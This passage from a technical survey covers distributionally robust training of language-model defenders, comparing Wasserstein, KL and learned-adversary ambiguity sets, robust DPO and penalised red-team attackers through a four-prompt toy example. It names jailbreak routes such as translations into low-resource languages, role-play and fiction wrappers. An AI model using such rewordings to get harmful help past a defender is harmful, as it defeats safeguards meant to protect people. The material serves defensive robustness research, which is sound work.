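Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, proved that this formula minimises the worst-case loss over a $W_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$, although no set of distributions appears in it. Replacing every input with its worst neighbour is a transport plan that moves no input farther than $\varepsilon$, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball. Conversely, every distribution in the ball has a plan whose moves are all at most $\varepsilon$ long, and no such move can raise an input's loss above that of its worst neighbour, so the two worst cases are equal.

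With a finite order, only the first half of the argument holds. The ball limits an average of the distances moved, so the adversary can leave some inputs unchanged and move others further than $\varepsilon$. The worst case is at least as bad as under a fixed budget per input. In the example, the worst-case losses are as follows:

| Order | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.176 | 0.971 |
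| 2 | 0.091 | 0.954 |
| ∞ | 0.081 | 0.936 |

At radius 0.1 the infinite-order ball contains only $p$, because no prompt has a neighbour within 0.1. The first-order ball of the same radius still lets a tenth of the prompts change. This difference matters more for text than for images. Pixels can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but the smallest edit to a prompt is one character, so a per-prompt budget smaller than that gives no protection.

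Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, work out how an adversary with a small radius divides its budget when the loss is differentiable. For order 2, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\ell(x)]+\kappa\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|^2\big]},$$

and the adversary moves each input by an amount proportional to the size of its gradient, so the inputs where the loss rises fastest move furthest. For infinite order, every input moves by the same amount. If the aim is to cause as many errors as possible, the adversary also saves budget by leaving alone the pictures that the network already gets wrong.

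It is less clear whether the stronger adversary produces better models. Staib and Jegelka trained classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and attacked them with a search that had a fixed budget per image. Ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step search did best, ahead of their own second-order method. They suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that countering the stronger adversary may have increased the model's loss under per-image attacks. The test also favoured ordinary adversarial training because it used the same kind of attack as that training. In a 2025 paper, Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by testing against both per-image and distributional attacks. They fine-tuned image classifiers that were already robust to per-image attacks, and found that second-order training improved robustness to distributional attacks without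 losing the original robustness. The gains were smaller for models whose earlier training had used tens of millions of synthetic images.

### Two advantages over reweighting

Staib and Jegelka also point out that a Wasserstein ball can give guarantees about inputs outside the training file. Suppose the distribution of user prompts lies within distance $\varepsilon_1$ of the file. By the triangle inequality, a worst-case bound at radius $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ around the file also covers an adversary who changes every user prompt by up to $\varepsilon_2$. A KL ball around the file can't give this guarantee if users send even one prompt that isn't in the file. If one user prompt in a million lies at distance 1 from a recorded request, it adds only a millionth to the first-order Wasserstein distance.

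The other advantage is that, under the 0–1 loss, a Wasserstein ball can distinguish between classifiers with equal error rates. Hu, Niu and colleagues showed that the worst reweighting ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate, wherever their mistakes fall. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for a Wasserstein ball with a small enough radius, the worst-case error is the ordinary error rate plus $\kappa/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the shortest distance from any correctly handled input to an input that the classifier gets wrong.

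Suppose two defenders each fail on 10 of 100 test prompts. Some of the first defender's refusals break after a change of distance 1, while all of the second defender's refusals hold up to distance 5. At a first-order radius of 0.01, their worst-case failure rates are 11 per cent and 10.2 per cent respectively. The worst-case rate over the ball is therefore lower for a defender whose good behaviour survives rewording, which the attack success rate on the original prompts does not measure.

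### What counts as near in text

All of these results take the ground cost as given. For the four prompts, a different cost gives a different worst case. Suppose $d$ counts edited characters on some scale, and the translation D is at distance 10 from every other prompt, with the remaining distances still 2. Moving A to D now adds only 0.095 to the loss per unit of distance, so the adversary prefers to move A to C. At a first-order radius of 0.1, it shifts 0.05 of the probability to C, and the loss is 0.1235 instead of 0.176. D gets no weight until the radius reaches 1.98, by which point all the probability is on C. The set includes distributions with some translations at every positive radius, but training would concentrate on C.

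*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to define a neighbourhood of a prompt: the number of edits, the distance between embeddings (vectors that a model computes to represent text), and membership in a family of rephrasings or changes of style. These definitions can produce very different neighbourhoods. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python programmer?" differ by one word, but a defender should answer the first and decline the second. A Hmong translation of a prompt may share no words with the original and still make the same request. An embedding model might place the two close together if its training covered Hmong well, and far apart if it did not. People judging paraphrases would probably accept the translation, but they might disagree about a request placed inside three pages of fiction.

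A small change to an image's pixels usually leaves the correct label unchanged, so adversarial training can reuse the original label. Reusing the original response is unsafe for prompts when the transport cost ignores meaning. A defender trained to answer every prompt within one word of a harmless question would learn to help with some harmful ones. Either the transport cost has to keep the meaning fixed, or a judge has to decide what a good answer to the new prompt would be. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* lists a mismatch between the transport cost and human ideas of similarity as one of the limits of Wasserstein methods for alignment.

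A paraphrase judge can serve as a ground cost that is zero for rewrites the judge accepts and infinite for the rest. Birrell and Shen describe the corresponding cost for images, zero within a fixed distance and infinite beyond it, which recovers ordinary adversarial training. The radius has no effect under such a cost, because every permitted move has zero cost. All four toy prompts are requests for the same harmful thing, so a judge that considered only meaning would let the adversary turn all of them into D, and the worst-case loss would be 1 at every radius. Birrell and Shen also analyse softer versions, in which the cost is zero within the fixed distance and increases progressively beyond it. A comparable cost for prompts could be zero for light rewording and higher for elaborate disguises, though somebody would still have to decide how much higher.

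Finding the worst rewrite is also harder than finding the worst image, because gradient ascent needs inputs that can change continuously, and tokens, the word fragments a model reads, can't. An attacker can instead perturb the tokens' embeddings, which do vary continuously, but the resulting vectors may not correspond to any text. Training a model to resist them may therefore waste effort on inputs nobody could type. A small ball in embedding space may also contain no real prompt except the original. If so, a low worst-case loss over the ball is weak evidence that the model handles rewordings well. Distributional Adversarial Training, a method from Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, combines continuous attacks of this kind with generated prompts.

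Wan and colleagues stay with real text, searching for language-model instructions that keep working when rephrased. A second model writes a few rewordings of the current instruction, a test on sample tasks identifies the worst, and the search favours instructions whose worst rewording still performs well. Sampling avoids impossible inputs, but the worst of a few samples is only a lower bound on the worst case over the neighbourhood. A rewording that the second model rarely writes is unlikely to affect the result, even if it lies well within the stated distance.

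A variant of the method learns the distance during the search, so that an edit counts as larger when it changes a part of the instruction where changes do the most damage. This makes sense for improving an instruction without breaking its essential parts. But the learned distance would give a poor ambiguity set for safety training, because the edits that most reliably defeat the defender would count as the largest and could fall outside the set.

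### Reweighting and moving together

A developer may fear both that rare recorded prompts will become common and that new wordings will appear. A Wasserstein ball can represent the first change only by paying to turn one prompt into another, which is expensive for prompts that have little in common. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, define a distance that allows both. The adversary first reweights $p$ into an intermediate distribution $\eta$, paying a divergence, and then moves $\eta$ to $q$, paying a transport cost:

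$$D^c(q\,\|\,p)=\min_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,p)+W_c(\eta,q)\big\}.$$

The adversary can skip either step, so this distance is never larger than the divergence alone or the transport cost alone. A combined ball therefore contains both simpler balls of the same radius.

When $D$ is the KL divergence, the dual joins the two earlier ones. For a given price, the transport step replaces each prompt's loss with the adjusted loss $\ell_\gamma$. What remains is the KL problem with $\ell_\gamma$ in place of $\ell$, and exponential tilting solves it:

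$$\max_{D^c(q\|p)\le\kappa}\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\inf_{\gamma>0}\Big\{\gamma\kappa+\gamma\log\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[e^{\ell_\gamma(x)/\gamma}\big]\Big\}.$$

The price $\gamma$ also acts as the temperature. A prompt gains weight if its own loss is high or if it has a cheap rewrite with a high loss. With the original distances and a radius of 0.1, the three kinds of ball give these worst cases:

| Set | A | B | C | D | Expected loss |
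|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.784 | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.147 |
| First-order Wasserstein | 0.800 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.176 |
| Combined | 0.774 | 0.112 | 0.023 | 0.090 | 0.184 |

Only the combined adversary raises B, C and D at once. It uses about a tenth of its budget on reweighting and the rest on translations. That split depends on the units, because the definition adds nats of divergence to units of distance. If all the distances doubled, a given translation would use more of the budget, while a given reweighting would use the same amount. A developer using such a set therefore has to choose how many nats count as one unit of distance, as well as the radius.

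*Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) constructs a similar combination differently. It attaches a weight to each outcome and lets the adversary change both the outcome and its weight, at a joint cost, while the weights must average 1. Different choices of cost recover the f-divergence balls and the Wasserstein balls as special cases. Birrell and Ebrahimi note that for f-divergences their method matches this framework under a particular choice of cost, but neither approach contains the other in general.

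The evidence that combined sets help comes from images. Birrell and Ebrahimi added reweighting to three existing adversarial training methods, with little extra computation. They report that performance against AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks, improved by 1.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images. Applying the method to prompts would still require a ground cost for text and a way to search for rewrites.

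### Wasserstein and KL versions of robust DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, compares its two versions of robust DPO on the same preference data. (Wasserstein sets also appear in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026), but there they describe uncertainty about the reward function, not about prompts.)

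The KL version perturbs only the weights of the recorded comparisons, using the exponential tilting of the previous section. The Wasserstein version, as defined, perturbs the records themselves, so the prompt, either answer or the preference label can change within a limit set by the radius. Its practical algorithm adds a penalty to the ordinary DPO loss instead of constructing changed records. The penalty equals the radius times the root-mean-square size of the loss gradient with respect to the record, which is the small-radius formula for order 2 given earlier.

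The theorem behind this shortcut assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of records $n$ grows, so it applies to small perturbations. A gradient with respect to text also requires a continuous representation, such as embeddings. The penalty therefore encourages the loss to change slowly around each recorded comparison, but it guarantees nothing about a translation or a role-play scene, which may be far away in that representation.

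The paper proves that both versions recover their ideal robust parameters with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, for a simplified class of models and under conditions on how well the data cover the set. The rate for ordinary DPO is $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO, although a sharper proof might narrow the gap.

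For the largest experiments, a reward model scored ten answers to each prompt in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and the best and worst answers formed the training pairs. The table shows the scores, in per cent, of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, after each kind of training.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | KL version | Wasserstein version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 55 | 74 | 62 |
| Varied hard reasoning (BBH) | 45 | 46 | 45 |
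| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 8 | 19 | 6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| Reasoning over stories (MUSR) | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 30 | 32 | 30 |

The KL version gained most, mainly in following instructions and in mathematics, while the Wasserstein version improved clearly only in following instructions. The two were closer on a 1-billion-parameter model. The Wasserstein version needs a second gradient computation, and the researchers did not have the resources to run it on the 8-billion-parameter model. The KL version raised that model's mathematics score from 3 per cent to between 22 and 24 per cent, but lowered its score for reasoning over stories from 44 to between 34 and 36. The initial mathematics score was lower than the 3-billion-parameter model's 8 per cent, which suggests that ordinary DPO had damaged the larger model, and part of the gain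 may come from avoiding that damage.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated it with preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Ordinary DPO performed worse as the preferences changed, while both robust versions held steady. The shift was in the simulated raters' preferences, so neither this experiment nor the benchmark scores test a defender against new wordings of harmful requests.

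## Learned adversaries with limited flexibility

An f-divergence ball contains every reweighting of the data within its radius, including those that put most of the weight on a single odd or mislabelled prompt. A learned adversary is a second neural network, with parameters $\psi$, and it limits the ambiguity set to the distributions it can represent. A network tends to treat similar prompts similarly, so it usually can't raise the weight of one prompt without raising the weights of others like it.

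### Tying two prompts together

Suppose the network in the four-prompt example can't distinguish B from C, because both are rewordings, so it must multiply their probabilities by the same ratio. Their combined probability under $p$ is 0.10, so the ratio can't exceed 10. At a ratio of 10, B has probability 0.90, C has 0.10, and the expected loss is 0.36. An adversary that could choose the weights freely could put all the probability on C, for a loss of 0.90. Enlarging the radius doesn't close this gap, because the restricted worst-case loss stops growing at a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, about 2.3, while the unrestricted one keeps growing until 4.61.

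The figure of 0.36 came up earlier, when someone had grouped B and C by hand. Here the grouping depends on which prompts the network can distinguish, and the developer may not know which those are.

A smaller set also gives a weaker guarantee. If training reduced the loss on B to zero and left the losses on A and C unchanged, the restricted worst case would fall from 0.36 to 0.09, but the defender would still comply with C nine times in ten.

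### P-DRO: a language model as the adversary

In 2021, Michel and colleagues introduced parametric DRO (P-DRO) and used it to train classifiers on texts $x$ with labels $y$. Their adversary is a small language model that assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to a marker for $y$ followed by $x$. The ambiguity set contains every $q_\psi$ with $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,p)\le\kappa$.

Before the game starts, the adversary learns to imitate the classifier's training data, ending with parameters $\psi_0$. The classifier (the defender) and the adversary then update at the same time.

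The obvious way to train the defender would be to draw examples from $q_\psi$. Michel and colleagues avoided this because a poor adversary would then teach the defender from unrealistic texts with unreliable labels. They instead kept the real examples and multiplied each loss by a likelihood ratio. Since nobody can compute $p(x,y)$ for real text, the initial adversary stands in for it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)}\,\ell_\theta(x,y)\right].$$

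An example gains weight if the adversary's probability of producing it has risen since the start of training. The ratio of current to initial probability begins at 1 for every example, so the first update is the same as in ordinary training. The defender never trains on sentences the adversary generated.

This makes the quality of the adversary's writing less important. Michel and colleagues replaced their transformer adversary with a much weaker recurrent network, which had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 227 instead of 50. The defender's accuracy on its worst group of examples rose from 35.0 to 43.7 per cent. Results varied a good deal between runs, so the weaker network may not be better, but there is no sign that fluent text helped.

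Training the adversary takes several more approximations. Keeping it inside the KL ball would mean projecting a network's parameters back onto the ball after each update, which is intractable. P-DRO therefore fixes a temperature $\tau$ instead of a radius. If the ratio of $p$ to $q_{\psi_0}$ is treated as constant, maximising the penalised loss then amounts, as with the KL ball, to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\,\|\,q_\tau)$, where $q_\tau$ is the exponentially tilted distribution. An adversary with unlimited flexibility would equal $q_\tau$, but a small language model can only approximate it.

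That divergence is an average over the adversary's own text, so estimating its gradient requires samples from $q_\psi$, and the estimates are very noisy. Michel and colleagues minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q_\tau\,\|\,q_\psi)$ instead. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on $\psi$, this equals

$$-\frac{1}{Z_\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[e^{\ell_\theta(x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\big].$$

The adversary's update is now ordinary language-model training on real examples, with more weight on those the defender gets wrong.

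The normaliser $Z_\tau$ is the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$ over the whole dataset, which would be too slow to recompute at every step, so P-DRO uses a running average over the last few minibatches. With a short window, the estimate may miss the rare examples with very high losses and be too low, while a long window includes losses from an outdated version of the defender.

Michel and colleagues call the reversal of the KL divergence a "rather crude approximation". If the adversary could represent $q_\tau$ exactly, both directions would have the same solution. With a restricted adversary they differ, as the four prompts show:

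| Adversary | A | B | C | Expected loss | KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free weights, τ = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.402 | 1.11 |
| Same ratio for B and C, τ = 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.157 | 0.22 |
| Same ratio, reversed KL, τ = 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.214 | 0.58 |
| Same ratio, no limit | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.360 | 2.30 |

The tilted distribution gives B and C a combined probability of 0.53, mostly because of C. The reversed objective reproduces this total, but the shared ratio forces the adversary to split it nine to one in B's favour, so C receives little of the extra weight it caused. The resulting distribution is more aggressive than the true optimum at the same temperature.

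The approximation makes training much more stable. In a small test with points in a plane, Michel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a common domain and one fifty times rarer. With no limit on the adversary, training diverged. An explicit KL limit raised accuracy on the worse domain to 58.4 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 9.3 points between runs. The temperature and the reversed KL together gave 64.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

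This set can be called a KL ball only if the ball is centered on the unknown distribution that produced the training file. A language model gives some probability to every possible string, so its KL divergence from the finite file is infinite, and a KL ball around the file would contain no language models. Training uses the adversary's probabilities only for the examples in the file, so the probability the adversary gives to other text doesn't directly affect the defender.

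### Choosing a model without knowing the groups

Developers usually stop training when the average loss on held-out data stops falling. This is a poor rule for a defender whose training deliberately accepts a higher average loss to reduce the worst-case loss. The right quantity to track is the worst-case loss on the held-out data, but computing it would require training a new adversary for each saved defender.

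P-DRO stores the weights that each past adversary gives to the held-out examples, computes every candidate defender's loss under each set of weights, and selects the defender whose highest loss is lowest. It excludes adversaries whose estimated KL divergence exceeds $\ln 10$, which is the divergence of an adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a tenth of the examples.

In one test, choosing the stopping point by average error led to zero per cent accuracy on the worst group of validation examples. Choosing it with the stored adversaries raised this to about 32 per cent, and using the true groups raised it to 51 per cent. The benefit was less clear for choosing hyperparameters, where average error gave 31.0 per cent and the stored adversaries gave 35.7 per cent, with standard deviations of about 12 points.

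Temperature had little effect on worst-group accuracy, which was 39.7 per cent at $\tau=0.1$ and 44.7 per cent at both 0.01 and 0.001. Changing the adversary's learning rate by a factor of ten in either direction lowered accuracy from 44.7 per cent to below 29. At temperatures this low, a modest difference in loss produces a large difference in weight, so the learning rate probably did more than the temperature to limit the distributions the defender faced.

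### RP-DRO: learning the weights directly

Since P-DRO uses its language model only to compute ratios, one can also learn the ratio without a language model. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, call this method RP-DRO. The adversary is now a network that reads an example and outputs a score. If $s_i$ is the score of example $i$ in a minibatch of $n$, exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum gives the weights:

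$$\tilde r_i=\frac{\exp(s_i)}{\exp(s_1)+\dots+\exp(s_n)}.$$

The division prevents the adversary from raising the total loss by giving every example a larger weight. The adversary then maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_i\,\ell_\theta(x_i,y_i)-\tau\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde r_i\log\tilde r_i,$$

and the defender minimises the first sum. Up to a constant, the second sum is the KL divergence from equal weights. Both sums run over real examples, so the adversary can follow the gradient of its actual objective, and RP-DRO has no need for the reversed KL or the running normaliser. In the table above, it aims for the second row.

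A drawback is that an example's weight depends on which others share its minibatch. In a batch of one, every example has weight 1 and the method reduces to ordinary training. In a text classification test, worst-group accuracy rose from 37.5 per cent with batches of four to 44.2 per cent with batches of 64. Training a second network also takes extra computation, although RP-DRO is faster than P-DRO.

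### Results on two text datasets

Michel and colleagues built the first dataset, BiasedSST, from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added "so ," to the start of 95 per cent of the negative reviews and 5 per cent of the positive ones. A classifier can then do well on average by treating "so" as a sign of a negative review, while still failing on the few reviews that break the pattern.

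The second dataset, FDCL18, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. Earlier research found that classifiers trained on such data associate the dialects of minority speakers with toxicity. Each group combines a label with a variety of English assigned by an automatic classifier.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Robust" means accuracy on the worst group in the test data, so it measures performance on groups that people care about, not the worst case over the ambiguity set. The nonparametric method uses a KL ball with free weights, which are solved for separately in each minibatch. Only the oracle is given the groups during training.

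| Method | BiasedSST robust | BiasedSST average | FDCL18 robust | FDCL18 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 | 95.1 | 19.6 | 81.6 |
| Nonparametric KL | 28.1 | 92.5 | 17.5 | 81.2 |
| P-DRO | 35.0 | 84.2 | 30.3 | 79.9 |
| RP-DRO | 50.7 | 86.6 | 53.5 | 76.6 |
| Oracle | 67.7 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 72.4 |

RP-DRO comes closest to the oracle on both datasets and almost matches it on the tweets, but its average accuracy drops considerably, by 8.5 points on the reviews and 4.9 on the tweets. P-DRO's robust scores varied by about 10 points between runs, so its advantage over the free KL ball is much less certain than RP-DRO's.

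Some of the differences on the tweets come from model selection. When Michel and colleagues repeated that comparison with group labels for the validation data, the free KL ball's robust accuracy rose from 17.5 to 43.1 per cent and P-DRO's from 30.3 to 47.6. Training with the free KL ball had evidently produced some good classifiers that its selection rule did not pick.

These are early results on small classifiers, a recurrent network for the reviews and BERT for the tweets. Every test example belongs to a kind that also occurs in the training data. RP-DRO also doesn't always find the right groups. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour from images of faces, it raised robust accuracy from 40.3 to 55.8 per cent, while the oracle reached 89.2 per cent.

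### Why a weaker adversary can train a better model

A restricted adversary can beat a free one, even though the free one always finds a worst case at least as bad. One explanation is that an adversary that can weight each example freely gives a lot of weight to those with noisy labels. A learned adversary has to find features that the high-loss examples share, which is difficult if the errors are random. When Michel and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training labels on BiasedSST with random ones, average accuracy fell by about 20 points with free weights but only about 5 with RP-DRO.

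The weights fit this account. Positive reviews that begin with "so" make up 2.5 per cent of the dataset, 9 per cent of the tenth of examples with the highest losses, and 26 per cent of the tenth that RP-DRO weighted most heavily. The ten reviews with the most weight were all in this group, while the ten with the highest losses were mostly ambiguous or unusual negative reviews.

A limited architecture can't be the whole explanation, because a large enough network could learn to reproduce the free weights, noise included. Michel and colleagues suspected that the adversary never has time to do so before the defender changes. They tested this in a small simulation by giving the adversary more updates per classifier update. The classifier's robust accuracy fell as these updates increased, and it fell further with larger adversaries. Even with a linear classifier and a linear adversary, where the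 game has a well-defined solution, training failed to converge when the adversary took 100 steps at a time.

The set of prompt distributions that shapes the defender is therefore smaller than one would expect from the architecture and the KL penalty. It also depends on the learning rates and the number of steps, so a developer who gives the adversary more computation may enlarge the set unintentionally. Ignoring isolated failures helps if they are labelling errors, but it can weaken a defence against jailbreaks, because an attacker who finds one prompt that works can reuse it.

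### Generators that supply new data

Neither method could give D any weight, since D isn't in the data. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, use a generative model as the adversary too, but train the defender on what it generates. Their method, GAS-DRO, works with models that learn by reconstructing real data. A diffusion model, for instance, adds noise to an example in many small steps and learns to remove it. The ambiguity set contains every setting of the generator whose reconstruction loss $J$ on the nominal data stays within a budget:

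$$\mathcal{Q}=\{q_\psi : J(\psi,p)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Wen and Yang prove that $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi)$ is at most $J(\psi,p)$ plus terms that don't depend on $\psi$. This reversed divergence allows new outcomes, which here come from the generator rather than from a list drawn up in advance.

In each round, the generator trains by reinforcement learning against the current defender. Its reward is the defender's loss minus a penalty on the reconstruction loss. The penalty becomes heavier if the reconstruction loss exceeds the budget and lighter otherwise. The generator then produces a dataset, and the defender trains on it.

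The paper gives a convergence guarantee, but the proof assumes that the generator solves its penalised problem exactly at every step, which gradient updates on a neural network don't ensure. A separate result bounds the error due to the choice of generator. It assumes that the generator can come within Wasserstein distance $\Gamma$ of every test distribution that might occur, and that the budget is large enough to allow this. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the worst-case loss found by the ideal generator is at most $L\Gamma$ below the true worst-case loss.

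In their experiments, Wen and Yang forecast carbon emissions per unit of electricity. They trained on two years of data from one Californian grid region and tested on 14 datasets from other years and places.

| Method | Average squared error | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|
| GAS-DRO | 0.0163 | 0.0509 |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 |
| Ordinary training with generated data added | 0.0271 | 0.0834 |
| KL ball | 0.0288 | 0.0831 |
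| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 |

Adding data from a generator without adversarial training removed 40 per cent of the average error. Training the generator against the forecaster removed another 24 per cent of the original error. The comparison may be unfair to P-DRO, which needs exact probabilities but here used a diffusion model, for which they are hard to compute. GAS-DRO took 1,897 seconds to train, compared with 143 for ordinary training.

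Larger generators helped in these tests. Halving the width of the diffusion model raised the worst-dataset error from 0.0509 to 0.0608. Larger adversaries had the opposite effect in the RP-DRO simulation. A more flexible reweighting network can single out noisy examples in a fixed dataset, while a more flexible generator can produce realistic data that a weaker one would not. The average error also depended on the budget. It was lowest at $\varepsilon=0.015$ and rose on either side.

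Wen and Yang argue that the limit on reconstruction loss keeps the generated data consistent with the nominal distribution. The four prompts suggest a looser connection for the divergence that this limit controls. If a generator produced D half the time and otherwise sampled from $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Replacing D with random letters would give exactly the same value. This divergence increases when a generator neglects real data, but it is barely affected by what else the generator produces. If the generated data look realistic, much of that realism must come from the generator's architecture and initial training.

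### Learning where to move each input

An earlier method also produced new data, but from a Wasserstein ball. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train a network $T$ that moves every input $x$ to a new position $T(x)$, at a price that grows with the squared distance:

$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ell_\theta(T(x))-\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,\|x-T(x)\|^2\right].$$

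When $p$ has a continuous density, the best map gives the same value as a search over all distributions with the same penalty on squared Wasserstein distance. The method of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi runs a separate search for each input. Here one network learns how to move every input, and it can be applied to inputs it has never seen. Xu and colleagues build the network as a flow, which carries the inputs along continuous paths. A flow is reversible, so it can't send two different inputs to the same place and can't produce the worst case in which A, B and C all become D.

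In a test on CIFAR-10, the flow reduced a classifier's accuracy from 87.0 to 24.2 per cent. Two versions of a standard image-by-image attack reduced it only to 61.4 and 41.6 per cent with the same average squared change. Part of the flow's advantage is that it was allowed to change some images more than others. Classifiers that Xu and colleagues trained with the flow resisted strong attacks better than classifiers trained with the method of Sinha and colleagues, but the difference was small for weak attacks.

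A flow can also succeed by changing an input's true class. In a privacy experiment meant to disguise the data, Xu and colleagues' flow turned handwritten 0s into 8s. In adversarial training, these images would keep the label 0, so the classifier would learn to label 8s as 0s.

### From classifiers to prompts

Reweighting is the easiest part to apply to prompts. An RP-DRO adversary could take harmful and harmless requests as input and learn which kinds the defender handles badly, without anyone naming those kinds in advance. If the defender often failed on role-play prompts, the adversary could raise the weight of all role-play prompts, including those the defender currently refuses.

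Recent work with language models has mostly used simpler restrictions. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sorts training prompts into bins and gives each bin a single weight, which rises with the recent loss in that bin. The method corrects for how often each bin appears, so that a common but easy bin doesn't outweigh a rare and difficult one. As in P-DRO, the weights change the size of the updates, and the prompts still come from the data. B and C would have the same ratio if they were in the same bin.

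*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* places an f-divergence ball around adversarial examples instead of recorded prompts. It first perturbs the prompts' embeddings with an attack, then shifts weight within the ball toward the perturbed examples with the highest losses. This adds very little computation, but the weights can vary freely from example to example, so the method lacks the protection against isolated bad labels that a learned ratio seems to give. *TPO* (2026) combines several restrictions for preference data. Its adversary can flip the recorded preference subject to a penalty, perturb the prompt's embedding and change the weights of whole groups.

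Moving prompts with a flow is harder, because a flow needs a continuous space with meaningful distances. Michel points out that sentences have no standard measure of distance. A flow could move embeddings instead, but the moved embeddings may not correspond to any text.

Generation suits prompts better, since language models are good at writing them. The set in GAS-DRO even has a natural counterpart. The average language-model loss on prompts from $p$ is

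$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q_\psi(x)]=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\psi),$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the generator. A developer could thus reward a prompt writer for making the defender fail while capping its loss on a log of user prompts, and the cap would be a limit on the reversed KL divergence. Such a set could contain D.

The cap would do little to keep the prompts sensible, however. A prompt of twenty words usually has a loss of well over 20 nats, and a generator could devote half its output to anything at all by adding 0.69. The developer would need a separate check that the new prompts are valid, and a standard for a good answer to each. (In the forecasting task, each generated series already includes the value to be predicted.)

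Hu and colleagues address part of this by using a diffusion language model, which produces text by gradually restoring a corrupted version, to approximate the joint distribution of prompts and responses. The model supplies varied prompts that are likely under that distribution, and a continuous attack on the embeddings then looks for the most damaging perturbations. They report substantially better robustness than earlier methods. The generator broadens the centre of the set but leaves the adversarial search to the attack, so training doesn't push the generator toward the defender's failures. Reinforcement learning does push a red-team attacker toward those failures, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence of its prompts from those of its starting model.

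## The set defined by a penalised attacker

A red-team attacker's reward and KL penalty together nearly define an ambiguity set. The KL term penalises the attacker for drifting from a reference generator, usually the model it was initialised from.

### The attacker's best distribution

Let $s$ be a seed request from a distribution $\xi$, and let $g(x\mid s)$ be the probability that the reference generator rewrites $s$ as the prompt $x$. Let $r(s,x)$ be the attacker's reward for $x$, averaged over the defender's possible answers. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give the usual objective in essentially this form:

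$$\max_q\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\xi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}[r(s,x)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,g(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

For each seed, this is the penalised problem that exponential tilting solved for the KL ball, with the reward in place of the loss and $g$ in place of $p$. The same algebra gives the maximiser:

$$q_\tau(x\mid s)=\frac{g(x\mid s)\,e^{r(s,x)/\tau}}{Z_\tau(s)}.$$

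Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, state this optimum for an attacker whose reward is a toxicity classifier's score.

Suppose the reward equals the defender's loss. Then no distribution with the same or a smaller divergence from $g$ has a higher expected loss than $q_\tau$, because such a distribution would also score higher on the penalised objective, which $q_\tau$ maximises. A perfectly trained attacker therefore produces the worst-case distribution in a KL ball. But the ball is centred on the reference generator $g$, and the distribution $p$ of users' prompts doesn't appear in the formula.

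### The four prompts with a new centre

Suppose the four prompts are all the possible rewrites of one harmful seed. The reference generator produces A with probability 0.5, B with probability 0.3, C with probability 0 and D with probability 0.2. At $\tau=0.2$, tilting multiplies these probabilities by the same factors as before (1.28 for A, 4.48 for B and 148 for D). The products are 0.642, 1.345 and 29.68, and dividing them by their sum gives the last row of the table.

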